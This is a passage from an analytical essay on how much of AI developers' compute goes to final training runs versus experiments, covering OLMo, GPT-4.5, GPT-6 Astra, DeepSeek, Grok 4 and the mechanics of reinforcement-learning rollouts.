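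The totals leave out 4.9 million hours that the institute used to generate training data on a supercomputer with AMD chips. Morrison and colleagues keep these hours separate because the chips aren't comparable. Measured in electricity, the final runs' share falls from 19% to 16% when data generation is included.

The largest run in the family, which trained the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and its base model, took about 1.22 million GPU-hours. That is 82% of the compute for final runs, the same share as GPT-4.5 had at OpenAI, but only 15% of all the GPU-hours in the table.

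Accounts of the institute's earlier OLMo models differ. Morrison and colleagues recall that development was about half of the total, while López-Rauhut and colleagues say final training accounted for two-thirds of the environmental impact. The two accounts would agree if development used half as much compute as the final runs, or a third of the total. Either way, total compute was between 1.5 and 2 times the compute for the final runs, a far lower ratio than Olmo 3's.

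### From a ratio of 2 to a ratio of 10

Dividing total development compute by the compute of the final runs puts the records on one scale.

| Case | Final runs' share | Total ÷ final |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier OLMo models | 50–67% | 1.5–2 |
| OPT-175B | about 50% | about 2 |
| BLOOM | 31–37% | 2.7–3.2 |
| MiniMax | 18–23% | 4.4–5.6 |
| Olmo 3 | 18% | 5.6 |
| Z.ai | 9–12% | 8–11 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 10 |
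| Moshi | under 4% | over 25 |

Cottier and colleagues based their 2024 estimate, a range of 1.2 to 4 with a median of 2.2, on cases from the top of this table and on GPT-3, whose smaller versions added 14% to the compute of the main run. They treated that 14% as a minimum because it leaves out failures and other experiments. They also had a report of one unit of experimentation for every two of training across Meta's AI infrastructure, but the training figure included some tuning and retraining, which understates experimentation's share. They set the upper limit of 4 because they judged that a developer might need several large experiments before the final run.

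Scope explains a good part of the gap between these figures and the later ones. A project's record usually begins when the project does and omits research the team inherited, while a company's bill covers all its compute. Suppose a company runs three projects and spends $12 million on experiments and $10 million on a final run for each, so each project's total is 2.2 times the cost of its final run. The company releases two of the models, abandons the third, and spends another $30 million on research outside any project. Its total is $96 million, which is 4.8 times the $20 million it spent on the final runs of released models.

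Moshi is a single project with the highest ratio, so it seems to break this pattern. But Kyutai was a new lab and built Moshi from scratch. López-Rauhut and colleagues argue that their record therefore includes early exploration that an established lab would have done under an earlier project. For those nine months, the project's costs were much closer to a whole lab's research budget than BLOOM's or OPT's were.

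Morrison and colleagues mainly attribute the higher ratio to post-training. Each new stage, they argue, brings its own settings and data choices to test, so a developer that once had a single cycle of experiments now has at least six. Their numbers only partly support this. If Olmo 3 had stopped after mid-training, with no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the ratio would still have been 4.9 instead of 5.6. Mid-training and data mixing used more development compute than all the post-training stages combined. Pre-training alone had a ratio of 3.2, which is also higher than the earlier OLMo figure. The institute seems to have experimented more at every stage, or recorded its experiments more fully.

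A smaller part of the difference arises because the recent figures are in dollars or chip-hours, whereas the GPT-3 evidence is in FLOP. Morrison and colleagues write that the gap between development and final runs would be larger in FLOP, but experiments have lower hardware utilisation, which would make the gap smaller.

### Whether followers need fewer experiments

Denain and Wu reason that if followers can learn from the leaders what works, they should devote a larger share of their R&D compute to final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, with a higher share than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share is about the same as OpenAI's.

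MiniMax appears to have learned from a leading developer's models. Anthropic accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to use as training material. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that even 10 million exchanges could amount to 100 billion tokens (word fragments), enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. But about half of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs went to Hailuo, a video generator, which conversations with a text model would have done little to improve. Z.ai may also have trained on Claude's output, since its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this evidence little weight because a model could learn to do so from AI-written text on the web.

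Three companies are too few to isolate the effect of distance from the frontier, because they differ in other ways too. MiniMax makes video and had the smallest budget. OpenAI's figure comes from a different year and depends mostly on GPT-4.5. If that model had fallen outside the period, OpenAI's share would have been less than 2%, and both Chinese companies would have seemed to show clearly that followers save on experiments. The estimates could also be off by a factor of two, which is about the difference between MiniMax and OpenAI.

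Even with data from thirty companies, the final run's share of compute spending would be a weak test of whether followers save money, because they can save on both experiments and the final run. For example, a leader might spend $90 million on experiments and $10 million on a final run. A follower that copies the best ideas might spend only $22.5 million on experiments and $2.5 million on training a smaller model on the leader's outputs. The final run would be 10% of the total for both, although the follower spent a quarter as much. Detecting such savings would require comparing what two companies spent to reach the same level of performance. Z.ai's R&D compute bill of $216 million was less than half of what OpenAI spent on final runs alone in 2024, but that is weak evidence of savings unless we know how close Z.ai's models came to OpenAI's in performance.

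The Epoch AI essay argues that copying is unlikely to replace most research. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, and a follower that learns of a new method needs months to make it work and train a model with it. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. The essay's best guess is that training on a stronger model's outputs could cut compute needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. Olmo 3 also suggests that copying has limits, since the Allen Institute could draw on years of published work about language models and still used 82% of its GPU-hours for development.

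Moshi provides the clearest evidence that existing knowledge reduces the need for experiments, because it allows a comparison within one lab. Kyutai's total compute for the underlying language model, a familiar kind of system with plenty of published guidance, was about 6.5 times that of the final run. For the main speech model, which had no close predecessor, it was about 40 times. Known methods seem to have greatly reduced development compute relative to the final run, but about 85% of the language model's compute still went to work other than that run.

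## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: one giant run against many smaller ones

GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, very likely had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The company's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so a shrinking budget doesn't explain the smaller run.

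### Why GPT-5 used less compute

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September of that year, new post-training techniques produced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model has $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, so tripling the post-training adds $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling the pre-training.

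Epoch AI also estimates that the new techniques gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, or $20 million in this illustration. It treats the tenfold reduction as rough because its data was limited and the reduction varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5 and perhaps got an even better model, but Epoch AI argues that it had too little time. Post-training at that scale needs many experiments and a large stock of good training tasks, and each experiment is slower and more expensive on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI analyst You told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Some people had also expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5.

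A hundredfold increase in pre-training compute over GPT-4 was out of reach anyway. Transformer puts the pre-training for such a model at 10²⁷ FLOP, which You estimated would occupy at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs, and probably about half of them, for three months. He called this "pretty irresponsible". The run might have needed an even larger share. At 35% utilisation and the H100's usual training speed, 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days takes about 370,000 H100s, and Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's entire fleet at the start of 2025 was 386,000 H100-equivalents.

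### GPT-6 and the return to larger runs

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training in eight months, and tripling it would then take a large amount of compute.

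The prediction was right. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, was its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5 (The Next Web, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*). GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI said the model's training run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Aidan Clark, a researcher at the company, said Astra's capabilities had improved more over those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, than Sol's had over its own predecessor's (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

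It is less certain how much larger the run was. OpenAI's Greg Brockman declined to discuss the model's internal details in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. However, PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that the GPUs were Grace Blackwell chips, each of which is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The comparison below assumes exactly 100,000 of them, the same 122 days as the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, and 35% utilisation. It also assumes OpenAI's fleet triples during 2026, in line with the company's forecast for electrical power.

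| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 63,000 | 250,000 |
| FLOP | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| Share of the fleet at the start | 40% | 14% |
| Share of the year's chip-hours | 7.5–10% | 2.6% |

On these assumptions, Astra used about four times as much compute as GPT-4.5. After 66 days, Astra would have passed the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used for Grok 4, which was still the largest known run on Epoch AI's list in September 2026.

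A fourfold increase is still below the old trend. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would have grown more than elevenfold in the 18 months between the two releases. To match that, OpenAI would have needed to run the 100,000 chips for almost a year or use nearly three times as many. A lower-precision number format might have doubled the FLOP, and a large amount of reinforcement learning would add more.

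No public estimate of training compute appears to exist for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was out by mid-November. If the run used 100,000 chips for six months, its share of the year's chip-hours would be 3.9%. Reaching 6% would have taken about nine months on the same number of chips. OpenAI's largest run has therefore grown again in absolute terms, but probably more slowly than its fleet.

### The case for one giant run

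A larger training run with known methods is a fairly safe investment. For years, more training compute reduced models' prediction errors so regularly that researchers called the pattern a scaling law. Experiments with new methods have no such record, and many produce nothing useful. But lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a product that people prefer, as GPT-4.5 showed.

One base model can also support many products. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that each step of the production process multiplies the others. A better pre-trained model learns faster in reinforcement learning because it makes fewer mistakes. The developer can also distil a large model by training a smaller one on its outputs, then sell the smaller one where speed or price matters most. The cost of the giant run is then spread over everything built from it.

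OpenAI has moved toward a single line of models. It shut down its video generator, Sora, which came from a different line, and Brockman explained that two lines are hard to sustain with limited compute. OpenAI kept image generation, which runs on the same architecture as its text models.

The third consideration is competition, since many customers want the best model and can switch quickly. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion while OpenAI's position with business customers weakened. Competition favours a giant run only if scale is the cheapest way to get the best model. In early 2025 it apparently wasn't, if You's account of how OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 and its smaller rival is right.

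### Doubling the run or improving the method

Researchers measure prediction errors as a "loss", which is lower for better models. A simple power law relates it to compute:

loss = floor + k × (efficiency × compute)^(−α)

The floor is the error that no amount of training removes, and k is a constant. Efficiency is 1 for today's methods and 3 for methods that get the same result with a third of the compute. The exponent α, assumed here to be 0.15, sets how quickly the loss falls.

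Doubling the compute removes 10% of the loss above the floor, since 2^(−0.15) is about 0.90. The next doubling takes twice as much additional compute and removes 10% of what remains. Experiments that triple efficiency remove 15% of the original loss above the floor, which is more than one doubling of compute removes but less than two. A different α would change these percentages but not their order, because the formula multiplies compute by efficiency, so a gain in either has the same effect.

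The cost of the experiments is then what matters. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training about 3 times as efficient each year, with a range of 2 to 6. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of R&D compute a year, and $900 million of experiments triples efficiency in time for that year's run. Suppose also that each $100 million of experiments improves efficiency by the same percentage, so $800 million improves it by a factor of 2.66. The table shows how much the year's run would have cost with the original methods.

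| Year | $100m run, $900m of experiments | $200m run, $800m of experiments | $1bn run, no experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300m | $531m | $1bn |
| 2 | $900m | $1.4bn | $1bn |
| 3 | $2.7bn | $3.7bn | $1bn |
| 6 | $73bn | $70bn | $1bn |

On these assumptions, 10% of R&D compute is too little for the final run. The developer with the $200 million run stays ahead of the one with the $100 million run for five years, and few AI companies can wait until the sixth to take the lead. Experiments still look essential, because spending everything on the final run and nothing on them produces the best model in the first year but the worst from the third year on.

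The example understates how well the developer that does no experiments would do, since it could copy published methods. It also attributes progress to the $900 million that partly comes from other companies and universities. Correcting either flaw would strengthen the case for a larger run.

Experiments are a much better investment when they lead to something like the reasoning techniques. If $900 million of experiments made training 10 times as efficient, a $100 million run would match a $1 billion run in the first year, and later models would benefit too. OpenAI was in roughly this position in 2025, when the best ways to improve its models were in post-training and required many tests rather than one long run. But an average threefold efficiency gain per year doesn't explain a 10% share for the largest run, so either developers expect more from their experiments or larger runs have costs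 that the formula leaves out.

### What a larger run costs besides the run

A larger training run can also make the model more expensive to serve. By a common rule of thumb, a developer that doubles training compute should increase both the model's size and its training data by about 41%. The cost of producing each word rises roughly in line with size. If the developer in the example spends $1 billion a year on serving customers, a 41% larger model would add about $410 million a year, roughly four times the extra $100 million for the run. An improvement in efficiency can make the model better without making it larger.

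Brockman gives this as a reason OpenAI doesn't make its models as large as it could. A large model is also slower and more expensive to run during reinforcement learning, so its size affects later training as well as sales. Astra's price is consistent with this. *欢迎进入AGI时代*, a Chinese report on the launch by 李, notes that Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, about 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Prices also reflect what customers will pay, so Astra may not cost 2.5 times as much to run.

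A better model can also need fewer tokens for the same task. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says this made GPT-5.5 cheaper than GPT-5.4 for most work despite a higher price per token. Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's outputs, can also reduce serving costs, though the developer then has to train both models. For this reason, Epoch AI is unsure how much serving costs influenced the GPT-5 decision.

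A giant run also displaces a lot of research. In December 2025, the largest data centre could have completed more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, according to Lee (2025) in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. A four-month run on all its chips would therefore use as much compute as more than 80 such runs. Few experiments need to be that large, so it would displace far more than 80 ordinary experiments.

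Splitting the budget across several runs also reduces the risk of total failure. Suppose any large run has a 25% chance of producing a model that isn't worth releasing. A developer that spends $1 billion on one run has that same chance of ending up with nothing to release. If it spends $250 million on each of four runs and their failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is only 0.4%. But each successful model would have 23% more loss above the floor than the $1 billion model would have had, which is a large sacrifice in quality for the lower risk. The failures probably wouldn't be independent either, since the four runs would share data, software and many design choices.

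It is usually better to do the runs one after another and learn from each. Epoch AI expects investors to take this approach to AI infrastructure. They can pay for a tenfold increase, see what it earns and then decide whether to pay for more, rather than paying for a thousandfold increase at once. A developer can likewise test a training recipe in smaller runs, which show how well it scales before most of the money is spent.

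The need for several products is probably the weakest reason to spread compute across many training runs. OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4 and 5.5 in less than a year, and only GPT-5.5 had a fully retrained base model. A company can therefore sell a wide range of models with few large pre-training runs. Products that need a different kind of model, such as video generators, are an exception, but OpenAI dealt with that problem by dropping video.

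### Why a run should last no more than about nine months

A developer with a fixed number of chips could make a run larger by training for longer. Past a certain length this stops being worthwhile, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI combines the threefold yearly gain from algorithms with a 1.35-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar. Together, these gains make each dollar of training about 4 times as productive every year.

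Suppose a developer has chosen a release date and has to decide when to start. If the run lasts *d* years, and its chips and methods stay as they were on the first day, its effective compute is proportional to:

d × 4.05^(−d)

A longer run adds chip time through the first term but loses progress through the second. The product is largest when *d* is 1/ln(4.05), or 0.715 years (8.6 months). This matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

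| Length of run | Effective compute, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 4 months | 80% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A two-year run would thus produce a worse model than a three-month run that finished on the same day. By this calculation, a four-month run gets 80% of the maximum for less than half the chip time of a nine-month run. Since the developer can always use the remaining chip time for experiments or customers, the sensible length is well below nine months, which is consistent with GPT-4.5's four-month run.

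The limit is less strict if a developer can upgrade a run while it is under way. Epoch AI thinks companies can add new chips mid-run with some engineering work, so it leaves growing budgets out of its main estimate. It keeps hardware progress in, because a company that buys chips today still gives up the chance to buy better ones later. With algorithmic progress alone, the same formula gives about 11 months.

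Because of this limit, a single run can use only a small part of a cluster's value. If a cluster loses its value evenly over five years, the longest sensible run, at 8.6 months, would use up 14% of it, or about $570 million for the $4 billion cluster in the earlier example. With the faster early depreciation that Cottier and colleagues assume, the same run on a new cluster could use up 21%, or about $840 million.

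The limit on the annual share is much looser. A run that occupied every chip for 8.6 months would take 72% of the year's compute if the fleet stayed the same size, and an equally long run on 40% of the chips would take 29%. OpenAI's runs have been far below either figure, mainly because OpenAI gives them a limited number of chips and its fleet keeps growing.

Training runs for leading language models have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and longer training has provided about a third of the growth in compute per run since 2018. Epoch AI expects this trend to reach its limit around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, larger runs will need more or faster chips.

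Developers could find those chips by giving the largest run a bigger share of their fleets, which Epoch AI thought could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two. OpenAI seems to have given Astra a smaller share, so it has room to raise it. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes after Astra. If those are Grace Blackwell chips, OpenAI uses them all for one run, and its fleet is by then three times its size at the end of 2025, the run would use about 19% of the fleet. That is about half of GPT-4.5's share when its run began.

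## DeepSeek and Grok 4: how reinforcement learning changes what counts as one run

A run that is almost entirely pre-training, such as DeepSeek-V3's, has a clear beginning and end. The Chinese company DeepSeek released that model in December 2024 and published the chip-hours for every stage. In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 and reported that it had scaled reinforcement learning up to the level of pre-training. Reinforcement learning makes it harder to decide what belongs to one run, because it can use chips in several places and a developer can apply it to the same base model many times.

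### DeepSeek's two bills

DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per hour for each of its H800 chips. It built its reasoning model, R1, from V3's base model. An earlier version, R1-Zero, helped produce R1's training examples.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3 training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
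| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
| Creating R1's training examples | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.08 million |
| R1 total | 147,000 | $0.29 million |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that its cost total excludes earlier research and small-scale experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total covers one run on 2,048 chips, and pre-training took less than two months. At $40,000 per chip, the cluster would have cost about $82 million to buy, 15 times the cost of the run.

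*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including about 20,000 H100s and H800s. It put the company's spending on servers at $1.6 billion and called the $6 million figure a very narrow portion of the total cost.

The V3 run occupied 4% of 50,000 chips and used 0.6% of the hours those chips could supply in a year. Both shares are probably too low for 2024, since DeepSeek still had many chips on order. Counting only the 20,000 H100s and H800s raises the share of chips to 10% and the share of annual hours to 1.6%. DeepSeek also shared its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, so fewer were available for AI. But V3's share of annual hours would match the 6% estimated for GPT-4.5 only if DeepSeek had about 5,500 chips available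 for AI.

Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left R1's compute out of the first version of its R1 paper because the figure would reveal how many chips the company had. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave the figures in the table, which put R1's cost at $294,000, or 5% of V3's. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. The $294,000 excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which ran on older A100 chips, and the cost of training V3's base model. Including the base model raises R1's cost to about $5.9 million.

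### One step of reinforcement learning

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of generating rollouts for a batch of tasks, scoring them and updating the weights. The training software then sends the new weights to the chips that generate the next batch.

In a common method called GRPO, each attempt's score counts relative to other attempts at the same task:

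advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model tries a maths problem 16 times and solves it four times, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The update makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, though generating them took just as much chip time.

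Generating rollouts is inference, and it usually takes most of the time in a step. In the tests for *RollPacker* (2025), rollouts took about 70% of the time, scoring 5% to 13%, and weight updates 21% to 23%. The rollout share depends heavily on answer length. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with longer reasoning, while *History Rhymes* (2025) reports more than 95% when answers could be 32,000 tokens or longer.

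Rollouts take a much smaller share of the FLOP than of the time. By a standard approximation, generating a token takes 2 FLOP for each weight the model uses, and training on that token takes 6. If the model trains on everything it generates, rollouts use a quarter of the FLOP, but they took 70% of the time in RollPacker's tests. The chips therefore work about a tenth as fast during rollouts as during updates. If updates achieve 35% utilisation, rollouts achieve about 4% and the whole step about 10%.

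Denain and Wu give two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 1% to 10% in their appendix and 5% to 20% in their main text. The lower range suits rollouts alone and the higher one suits the whole step, which may explain the difference. The 5% to 20% range is the right one for converting a run's total FLOP into dollars.

### Why utilisation is so low

A model writes an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Writing a single answer requires only about one operation per byte, which would leave the chip at about 0.3% of its peak speed. Generating many answers together helps because the chip can use each weight it reads for all of them. But the chip also has to store and reread a record of the preceding text for each answer, and *SortedRL* (2026) identifies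 this memory traffic as the main limit on rollout speed. In pre-training, the whole text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once.

Uneven answer lengths waste more time, because chips that finish early sit idle if the update has to wait for every answer. In RollPacker's tests, three-quarters of the answers were about 1,100 tokens or shorter, but the longest reached 16,000. *History Rhymes* found that the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. In the runs studied for *BatchGen* (2026), the last eight or fewer answers took 30% to 80% of rollout time.

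Developers can avoid much of this waiting by starting new rollouts before the update is finished, though some rollouts then come from slightly outdated weights. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested such a method and found that it worked best when the delay was limited to eight updates. The method reached about the same final performance as the usual approach with less compute.

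### Older and distant chips

In pre-training, all the chips exchange results at every step, so they need very fast connections. Reinforcement learning rollouts are largely independent of one another, so a distant group of chips only has to receive new weights and send back finished answers, which are just text.

Older chips also lag less at generating text than at training. An A100 has about a third of an H100's computing speed but 60% of its memory bandwidth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the H100's advantage at about 1.7 times for generation and 1.8 to 2.2 times for training. An A100 is therefore cheaper for rollouts if it rents for less than about 59% of the H100's price, as it can on the market for spare capacity.

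The difference is larger for the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China with ample memory bandwidth but little computing speed. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) reports that the H20 is 2.72 times as cost-efficient as the H800 for rollouts, while the H800 is 3.12 times as cost-efficient as the H20 for training. The system it describes divides reinforcement learning between different chips, giving each kind the work it does best. *HetRL* (2025), which tests another system, reports that adding chips of different types from other regions gave 1.09 to 1.77 times the throughput of using only chips of one type in a single region.

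A developer can even borrow chips that are serving customers. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replayed a day of customer requests and found that the serving chips used an average of only 18.9% of their computing capacity. Their system uses the spare capacity for rollouts and gives it back when customer requests increase. Since more than 95% of the weights don't change in a typical update, the system can send the changes to another data centre in under 20 seconds, even over a fairly slow connection. Throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems on a fixed set of chips. The tests were small, however, with models of at most 32 billion parameters and no more than 112 chips.

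Newer chips regain some of their advantage when a model learns to use tools or write software, because the model then has to read a lot of tool output, and reading many tokens at once needs computing speed. In Gao and colleagues' tests, such reading made up 77% to 86% of all tokens processed.

These methods make peak chip share harder to define. A run might use 10,000 chips continuously and another 20,000 borrowed from serving for a few hours each night. Chip-hours are a better measure of such a run, but the developer still has to decide whether to count the borrowed hours as training or serving. Counting them as training at the full rental price would raise the run's share of the annual compute budget, although the developer would have paid for those chips anyway.

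### Grok 4

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes running reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, the company's cluster of 200,000 chips. It also mentions a sixfold improvement in the compute efficiency of training. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the company used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3. If the two models had equally large pre-training runs, Grok 3's reinforcement learning took about a tenth as much compute as its pre-training.

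R&D World reported that Musk said at the launch that the tenfold increase applied to training as a whole. That is hard to reconcile with xAI's written account. With pre-training unchanged, a tenfold increase in the total would make reinforcement learning about nine times as large as pre-training.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It calculated the cost in two ways, from rental prices and from the chips' depreciation plus electricity. It also estimates that the run used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but cautions that its FLOP and chip-hour estimates both depend on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

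The two estimates are hard to reconcile. H100s would need to average 57% of their usual peak speed to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million hours. If half the hours went to pre-training at 35% utilisation and half to reinforcement learning at 10%, the total would be only 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An 8-bit number format, which doubles the H100's peak speed, could raise that to about 4 × 10²⁶. "Pretraining scale" could also refer to either FLOP or chip-hours. If the two stages took equal chip-hours at those utilisation rates, reinforcement learning would have used less than a third as many FLOP as pre-training.

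Chip-hours are a better guide than FLOP when comparing how much of a developer's budget different models used. Training GPT-4.5 took an estimated 185 million chip-hours, or 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilisation. On the same assumptions about number formats, training Grok 4 would have taken a third more chip-hours but slightly fewer FLOP.

### Diminishing returns from a fixed set of tasks

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips studying how performance improves with reinforcement learning. Pre-training reduces prediction errors along a power law, but they found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

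gain = maximum gain ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used, M is the compute that gives half the maximum gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the paper's best recipe, ScaleRL, B was about 2. At that value, the model gets 50% of the possible gain at M, 80% at 2M, 94% at 4M and 98.5% at 8M. The last doubling uses as much compute as all the reinforcement learning before it and adds less than 5% of the possible gain.

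The curve is predictable enough to use for planning. The researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results at 100,000 chip-hours. That run took at most a quarter of the study's chip time, because they first had to test many design choices in runs of up to 16,000 chip-hours.

Better methods can raise the maximum share of problems a model solves. Using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised it from 52% to 61%, and longer answers and larger batches also helped. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Developers therefore have good reason to spend on experiments and better base models, rather than only on continuing the same run.

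The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training tasks, which were mostly maths problems in this study. A developer can add new tasks, as xAI did when it expanded Grok 4's training from mainly maths and coding to many more domains. If half of Grok 4's estimated chip-hours went to reinforcement learning, that would be more than 1,000 times as many as in Khatri and colleagues' longest run, and the curve may look different at that scale.

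Results from DeepSeek also suggest that reinforcement learning can't replace pre-training entirely. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) credits a larger compute budget for the model's matching GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks, but says the model's knowledge of the world is narrower than that of leading closed models because it was trained with fewer total FLOP. Rush wrote in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, found that better pre-training improved the results of later reinforcement learning.

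### How much of training is now reinforcement learning

| Model | Share after pre-training | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | R1-Zero, data creation and R1 |
| Olmo 3 | 8% | Reinforcement learning only |
| Grok 4 | about 50% | Reinforcement learning only |
| Composer 2 | about 75% | All of Cursor's own training |
| Composer 2.5 | 85% | All of Cursor's own training |

Cursor built both Composer models on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, gave the figure for Composer 2, as reported in Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) gives the figure for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. Cursor's own training also includes further pre-training on code, so reinforcement learning took less than these shares.

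Cursor isn't typical of the largest developers, because it started with a finished base model and trained for a single purpose. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't appear to have published how they divided compute between pre-training and post-training for their 2026 models. The old ratio of 100 to 1 is clearly out of date, but the evidence doesn't show whether it is now normal to use half the compute for post-training, as xAI did.

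### Three ways to count a run

The narrowest rule for what counts as one run includes only pre-training. A second rule includes every stage that changes the released model's weights, and a third adds the chip time spent generating data for those stages. The table gives each model's compute relative to its pre-training compute.

| Model | Pre-training only | All training stages | All stages and synthetic data |
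|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Olmo 3 | 1 | 1.16 | about 2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | about 2 | unknown |

For R1, the second column includes V3's base model and R1's 41,000 hours. The last column adds R1-Zero and creating training examples. The last figure for Olmo 3 relies on Morrison and colleagues' electricity figures, which imply that generating data used roughly as much electricity as the final runs, though the data was also used in experiments.

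Counting only pre-training would leave out very little of V3's training compute but half of Grok 4's. If pre-training took 3% of a developer's annual compute and reinforcement learning took another 3%, the largest run's share would be 6%, and a forecast based on pre-training alone would be off by a factor of two.

Synthetic data can matter just as much. V3's pre-training took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. Generating a trillion tokens with a model of V3's size would take about 210,000 chip-hours at 10% utilisation. Producing a synthetic token can therefore take about as much compute as training on it once, and a larger model would need more to produce it. If a developer reuses the data for several models, only part of that compute should count towards each run.

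Another question, raised by Epoch AI, is whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger "teacher" model that generated its data. This is difficult to settle for DeepSeek because V3's post-training used outputs from an R1-series model, and R1 was trained from V3's base model. Adding all the compute used to train each model's teacher would count the same pre-training twice. It is better to leave that compute out when the teacher is a product or research model in its own right.

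Teachers that exist only to train another model are different. For V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as maths and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents this as one post-training process. Leaving out the specialists would omit most of the reinforcement learning that went into the released model, so their compute belongs to that model's final run.

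### Several releases from one base model

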